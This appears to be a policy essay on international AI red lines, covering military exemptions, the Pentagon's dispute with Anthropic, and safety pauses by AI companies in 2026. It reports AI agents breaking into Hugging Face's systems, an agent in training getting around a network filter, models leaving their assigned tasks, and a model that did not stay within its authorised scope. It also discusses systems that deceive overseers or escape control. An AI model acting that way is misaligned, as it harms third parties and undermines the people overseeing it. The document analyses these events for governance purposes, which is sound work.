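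The break-ins gave Hugging Face and OpenAI valuable information, but both could have got it with consent. Hugging Face learned about its weaknesses, which it could have found by ordering a penetration test. OpenAI learned that its agents would cooperate in an unauthorised attack, which it might not have believed otherwise. It later built decoy targets inside a simulation to measure how often a model leaves its assigned task, and got a figure of 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol without harming anyone.

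The harder problem is that good tests create the conditions for such accidents. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but testers often leave such safeguards off, as they do when testing for weapons knowledge. If a red line made every unauthorised break-in a serious offence, however careful the developer had been, some developers would test less, or test with the safeguards on and get falsely reassuring results.

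A rule against AI systems entering computers without the owner's authorisation would still be the right prohibition, and it would not restrict penetration testing, bug hunting or exploit confirmation. Drafters could deal with accidents by setting conditions on the tests, such as disconnecting test machines from the internet, having a second team check the isolation before each run, and telling any victim immediately. A company that had met these conditions could then expect a lighter penalty for an accident than one that had connected its agents to the internet without safeguards.

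## Military and national-security uses

A penetration tester needs the network owner's consent, but an army attacking an enemy's network will never get it. Defence ministries also do other work that the red lines would forbid, such as studying biological weapons and building machines that kill. A ministry's need for an AI system is legitimate if the use would be lawful in war and no safer method would do the job. By that test, ministries have a case for crossing some red lines, but not for using systems that escape their commanders' control or deceive them.

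### Weapons that select their own targets

Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone isn't autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

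Speed is one reason to want autonomous weapons. Suppose a ship detects 12 missiles 15 kilometres away, each flying at 300 metres a second. The crew has 50 seconds, or about four seconds per missile, which is too little time to assess each one. For decades, navies have had defensive guns that can fire automatically in such an emergency. Jamming is another reason, because a drone that loses its radio link must either continue without an operator or abandon its mission.

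A carefully worded red line can still allow the ship's guns. The example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* concerns weapons that kill people without meaningful human control. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. Under that rule, an army might keep a drone that recognises only tanks and searches a small area for ten minutes, but not one that targets infantry.

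If machines that hunt infantry were banned, armies would lose a possible way to clear trenches without risking their own soldiers. Remotely controlled drones are a partial substitute. Both sides in Ukraine fly some on fibre-optic cables, which resist jamming but limit the drone's range. The law also weakens the case for machines that hunt infantry, because soldiers may not attack someone who is surrendering or badly wounded, and nobody has publicly shown that a machine can reliably recognise such a person in battle.

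### State cyber operations

State hackers have their own government's permission to break into a computer, but not its owner's. A red line that requires the owner's permission forbids all cyber espionage, while one that accepts a government's permission restricts no state. International law doesn't generally prohibit espionage, and armies may lawfully attack military networks in war, so ministries would demand an exemption from any red line that requires the owner's permission.

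Some state operations also come close to the proposed red line on copying. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant around 2010. The plant's control system had no internet connection, so the worm had to copy itself from machine to machine, partly through USB sticks, without its makers approving each copy. They had limited each infected stick to three new machines, restricted the damage to one arrangement of industrial equipment, and set a date in 2012 when the worm would stop spreading, but it still reached many thousands of computers elsewhere.

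An AI agent doing the same job could find its own route, and nobody could approve its copies one by one. Under the Global Call's wording, a commander might authorise the copies in advance by naming the networks and setting a maximum number and an expiry date. The IDAIS red line would forbid the agent because it could copy itself without human help. The ministry could still use a worm like Stuxnet, which contained no AI and so would not have been stopped by a red line on AI.

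### Studying weapons an enemy might use

Biodefence researchers assess threats by finding out what an enemy's weapon could do, so that doctors and soldiers can prepare for it. In September 2001, the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. It also reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and planned to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine. Officials said all this work was defensive.

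The anthrax project was much easier to defend legally than the bomblet. The Biological Weapons Convention permits germs for protective purposes, but Article I separately bans equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", with no exception for research.

A ministry might ask an AI model how an enemy could alter a germ to defeat a vaccine. The answer could help researchers improve the vaccine, but it is also the kind of answer that a weapons red line should prevent. Threat assessors often need to know only whether such a change is feasible and which part of the vaccine would fail, so a model could answer many of their questions without producing a complete design. To ask the remaining questions, they would need permission under conditions like those for testing AI models.

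Other governments might mistake secret defensive work for a weapons programme and start their own in response. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention already exchange annual declarations about their biodefence programmes, though not all take part. They could also declare the AI models they use for threat assessment, without revealing the results of those assessments.

### Deceiving an enemy and deceiving a commander

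Article 37 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses such as decoys and false radio traffic, but forbids soldiers to pretend to surrender in order to kill. An AI system that invents radio traffic to fool an enemy doesn't cross the IDAIS red line on deception, which is about deceiving the system's designers and regulators.

A defense ministry can keep secrets from foreign inspectors, who might count as regulators under a treaty, without a model that misrepresents its abilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a state cover sensitive equipment during an inspection if it makes a reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

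A weapon that misreports its position or ignores a recall order endangers its own side. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires a weapon to stop or request further instructions if it can't complete an attack within its commander's limits. Soldiers must refuse plainly unlawful orders. Perhaps AI systems should too, but they can refuse openly.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin come closest to arguing otherwise in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They warn that new missiles could leave a president too little time to respond to a nuclear attack, and propose an AI system that would detect the attack and direct retaliation according to decisions people had made in advance. Such a system would not deceive anyone or exceed its orders. But the argument could be extended into a military reason for building a machine its own commanders can't stop,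 because an enemy who knows that nobody can call off the retaliation has less to gain by killing or frightening the president.

A nuclear launch system that nobody could stop might respond to a false alarm. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false, but such a system might have launched. Submarines that survive a first strike already serve the same military purpose more safely, because they let people retaliate later.

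### The exemptions governments have written

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor uses them. Because of the word "exclusively", a model that a company sells to both an army and the public must still comply with the Act in its civilian uses.

Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights excludes national defence entirely. Under Article 3(2), governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

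American policy permits autonomous weapons and regulates how the military approves them. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive binds only the Defense Department, which can revise it.

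The biological and chemical weapons conventions are much stricter. In Article I of each, states promise never to develop or stockpile these weapons under any circumstances, with no exemption for armies. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention permits some military uses of toxic chemicals, such as rocket fuel, but only if they do not use the chemical's toxicity as a weapon.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

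In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

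In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive defends limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance on different grounds (Amodei, 2026). He concedes that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but says today's AI isn't reliable enough to control them. He offered to help the department improve its reliability, but the department did not accept. His objection to mass surveillance is more a matter of principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

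The Pentagon argued mainly that a supplier should not decide how the military uses its tools. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in either disputed use. Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that officials would have had to call Anthropic in real time to request an exception. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that judges who later sided with the department accepted that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

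That fear is reasonable, since nobody can negotiate with a supplier during a missile attack. But the evidence that these two restrictions had caused such a problem is weak. The California court found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, enforce the contract by technical means, or alter a model already in use. The judges in Washington relied partly on the fact that Anthropic could train restrictions into later versions of the model.

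On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. When the deadline arrived, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In March, the department formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

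The courts have split over these measures. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation and the wider bans were unlawful, and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, ruling that the law behind it doesn't require bad intent. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that this law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

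Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. No decision was known by early December, so the department can still exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it.

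Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic remained a risk because it also forbids weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development among the military uses the company has permitted.

The dispute suggests that the two restrictions had so far barely hindered the military. The department had raised no security concern about them before the negotiations, and its spokesman disavowed both uses. But Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. One company's refusal therefore can't keep a government from using AI in these ways, whereas an international red line would apply to every supplier.

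### Talks on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines and ban blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The treaty's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, instead gave government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

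The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations, and 98 supported a binding instrument midway through the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few military powers can block what most states want.

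Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is close to the Global Call's proposed ban on delegating nuclear launch to AI, and neither government asked for an exception. But the statement isn't a treaty and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision itself. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack would still make the decision, but might not have time to check whether the warning was right.

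### Whether a red line can survive a security exemption

Critics of security exemptions can point out that the loss-of-control lines protect people from accidents, and a self-copying system that escapes from an army laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company. An exemption would also cover the work that outsiders can see least. If inspectors were barred from every building that a government calls military, a company with a defence contract could move its forbidden work into one of them.

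Governments can reply that they won't sign a treaty that leaves them weaker than a rival who cheats. The EU and the Council of Europe reached agreement on their texts by leaving defence out, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons that it forbids to its other members. Even states that accept an absolute ban may leave it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they fear Russia.

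The biological and chemical weapons conventions show that most governments will accept a weapons ban with no exemption when they do not need the weapon and fear others having it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the biological weapons convention opened for signature, partly because they added little to the American arsenal. But the Soviet Union signed that convention and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, so a ban with no exemption offers little protection without inspections.

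By the same reasoning, governments should find it easiest to accept AI red lines against things their own militaries don't want.

| Red line | What a ministry might want | Does it need an exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying without approval | Copies inside an enemy's isolated network | No, if a commander's advance limits count as approval |
| Self-improvement without approval | Faster research than a rival's | No, because it can approve each successor |
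| Deceiving overseers | Secrecy from foreign inspectors | No, because it can openly withhold information |
| AI control of nuclear launch | Retaliation after its leaders are dead | No, because surviving forces can retaliate under human control |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threat assessment | Not for weapons, but protective research needs supervised permission |
| Nuclear weapons | Help maintaining an existing arsenal | Yes, in states that keep such weapons |
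| Cyberattack | Espionage and attacks in wartime | Yes, unless the line covers only uncontrolled release or attacks on civilian infrastructure |
| Autonomous weapons | Missile defence and drones that resist jamming | Not for missile defence if the line covers only weapons that target people, but yes for machines that hunt soldiers |

The answers on copying and self-improvement assume rules that allow approved work. A defense ministry would probably resist the stricter IDAIS version of those rules. The red line on nuclear weapons also affects existing work, since Amodei says the US National Laboratories use Claude, and some of them design nuclear weapons.

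If negotiators put all these lines in one treaty, governments would probably demand a general security exemption to protect their cyber operations, which would also cover self-copying and deception. With separate agreements, governments could accept the loss-of-control lines without an exemption while they continued to argue about espionage. Inspectors would still need access to military laboratories to check compliance.

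## What AI companies have said and done about the cost

An AI company that expected a red line to rule out one of its products would have a strong reason to say so. AI companies have often complained about safety rules since 2024, but mostly about liability, state-by-state regulation and rivals who might not comply. Several have also stopped training or withheld models at their own expense, which gives some idea of what they can do without.

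### Promises that cost little to make

In May 2024, 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu among the signatories. Each company promised to publish the level of risk it would treat as intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below that level, according to the UK government's announcement.

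The Seoul promise is a red line without a specified threshold. The companies agreed to take advice from governments, but each sets its own threshold, so a company that badly wanted a product could set the threshold high enough to allow it. Still, by making the promise, the companies accepted, at least in principle, that some systems aren't worth building.

Staff who signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in 2025 gave up even less. They included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, but Transformer notes that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. An employee's signature doesn't bind the employer, and the call named no specific lines. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that the signatories wanted red lines to build on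 promises that companies had already made. A signatory could therefore reasonably have expected to give up nothing new.

### What the lobbying was about

The industry had more to lose from SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Much like the proposed red lines on weapons, it would have barred developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of enabling mass-casualty weapons or a hugely damaging cyberattack. Developers would also have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down.

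OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. Meta objected that the bill would discourage companies from publishing open models, because a developer can't control what other people do with them. Anthropic opposed the bill at first. It later told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added "we are not certain of this", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*.

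Meta's objection comes closest to naming a product that would be lost, and the objection has continued since the bill. Willison (2026) describes an industry letter defending open models that Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, which warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". A release prohibition could in effect ban open-weights models with dangerous hacking skills, because a developer cannot control a model after publishing it or easily remove those skills beforehand.

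None of these companies claimed that it needed a model to copy itself without permission or deceive an inspector. This is only weak evidence that no product needs these things, because SB 1047 didn't ban them and so companies lobbying on the bill had little reason to defend them. Companies may also keep quiet about products they haven't announced. OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher is a partial exception, since a fully autonomous version would cross the red lines on self-improvement.

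OpenAI has since moved towards accepting regulation. In June 2026, it proposed a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). This would suit OpenAI, whose main complaint was having to follow different rules in different states. Meanwhile, its president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's law on advanced AI.

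### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, according to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

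OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that the world might need to slow frontier development "at some point in the future", and Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed. By one count, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories disagreed about what might follow. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping", while another thought that an indefinite ban on AI development might soon become urgent.

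The AI Daily Brief reports the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could, in theory, stop themselves. Experts who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* answered that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Both points are fair, but neither implies that anyone needs the behaviour the red lines forbid.

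In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, although he did not want them to halt training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He argued that companies could gain this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" if they coordinated.

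That may be true of each company's position relative to its rivals, but patients would still wait longer for cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His case for slowing down therefore accepts that delay would do serious harm, though he doesn't suggest that any of those cures depends on an AI system escaping human control.

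Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him and also promised to admit independent evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman didn't think companies had to wait for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the evaluators but wanted both closed and open-source models to thrive. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's decision to hold back its own model. Meta's decision shows that a company can delay a product without a common rule, though other companies may not do the same.

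On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed limits on the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. But according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law that would let regulators block training, internal use or release when the risk is unacceptable. He also opposes any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm, which the industry usually complains about.

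Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. This is the closest a leading company has come to naming a product it would give up for good. The promise is hard to test, however. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

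AI companies may also benefit commercially from publicly supporting limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company gains from a rule that holds every company in place. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

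### Critics who want no brake

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Washington therefore objected because a slowdown might end America's lead, while Beijing objected because it might preserve that lead.

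The White House had already complained about international rules in its 2025 AI Action Plan, which Transformer quotes as objecting to "burdensome regulations" and "vague 'codes of conduct'". Vagueness is a reasonable criticism of several red lines, but clearer wording would answer it.

Some people in the industry distrust both regulators and large companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan for controlling AI includes no way to control the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the biggest companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

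| Complaint | Who makes it | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals won't slow down | OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their staff | A rule that binds every leading developer, with inspections |
| States will set conflicting rules | OpenAI | One national law |
| The wording is vague | The White House | Published thresholds |
| Big companies will write the rules | Le Pogam | An independent agency, though he distrusts regulators too |
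| Companies couldn't publish open models | Meta, over SB 1047 | Removing dangerous abilities first, where that is possible |

Only the complaint about open models concerns a product that even a narrow, well-enforced red line might eliminate. The other complaints could stop a treaty from being signed, but a company could make them about a rule that didn't eliminate any of its products.

### What the companies stopped

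Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, which took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company was protecting its competitive position, so regulators can learn little from the change about whether its products need any forbidden behaviour.

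Lawfare describes a similar condition from a market-leading company, which expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Antitrust law could make such coordination difficult, because competitors who agree to stop producing something may look like a cartel.

Even so, companies paused several times that year without waiting for their rivals. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, OpenAI deactivated the research prototype involved. In August, it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that it uses to prepare models for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then. The two-week pause took time but did not prevent the release of GPT-6 Astra, which began to reach customers on 3 September. Altman told a podcast that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development"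 to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic stopped a narrower range of work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests. A training environment is a simulated workplace where a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Anthropic gave no figure for the cost, and it continued to release models that autumn, including updates to Fable and Mythos.

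OpenAI's second pause was much wider. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The company later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but didn't quantify it. OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and no restart date was public by early December.

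These pauses show that safeguards were missing. OpenAI stopped because it couldn't reliably prevent its models from breaking into other companies' computers, not because the models had to do so to be useful. A pause can cost a company money even when its product doesn't need the behavior that prompted the pause.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case because customers missed out on a product that OpenAI had planned to release publicly in October. On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped the plan because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. A strict rule against unauthorised action could have had the same result, so a red line can keep a useful model off the market for a time.

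But a customer who uses an agent to reorganise one database gains nothing if it also accesses another. The case would count against the narrowness reply only if OpenAI had to make the model worse at its work to keep it within its scope. That is possible, since the persistence that makes an agent good at long tasks can also lead it to bypass a restriction. A comparison of the model before and after retraining would help settle the question, but none is public. OpenAI had not announced a new release date by early December.

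### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's latest delay is unusual because the company says no incident caused it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next Claude model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company would extend the delay if its safety work wasn't ready, and it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

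Amodei called such setbacks "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He thinks six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, it would have given up nearly half of it. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

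Customers have lost less so far because they can still use the current Claude models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Investors didn't seem alarmed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. The delay may not have caused the rise, since unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated all weekend.

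Anthropic has also begun an experiment that resembles a weak red line on self-improvement. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. As a rough estimate, a much stricter rule that banned all AI assistance in AI research might therefore cut the company's pace almost in half. The 14-day wait slows research far less, because older models can keep helping in the meantime.

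Critics think a 14-day wait is too short to be useful. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Claude is six generations away from a dangerous level of ability once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants the law to require, would add about 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he asked for in September.
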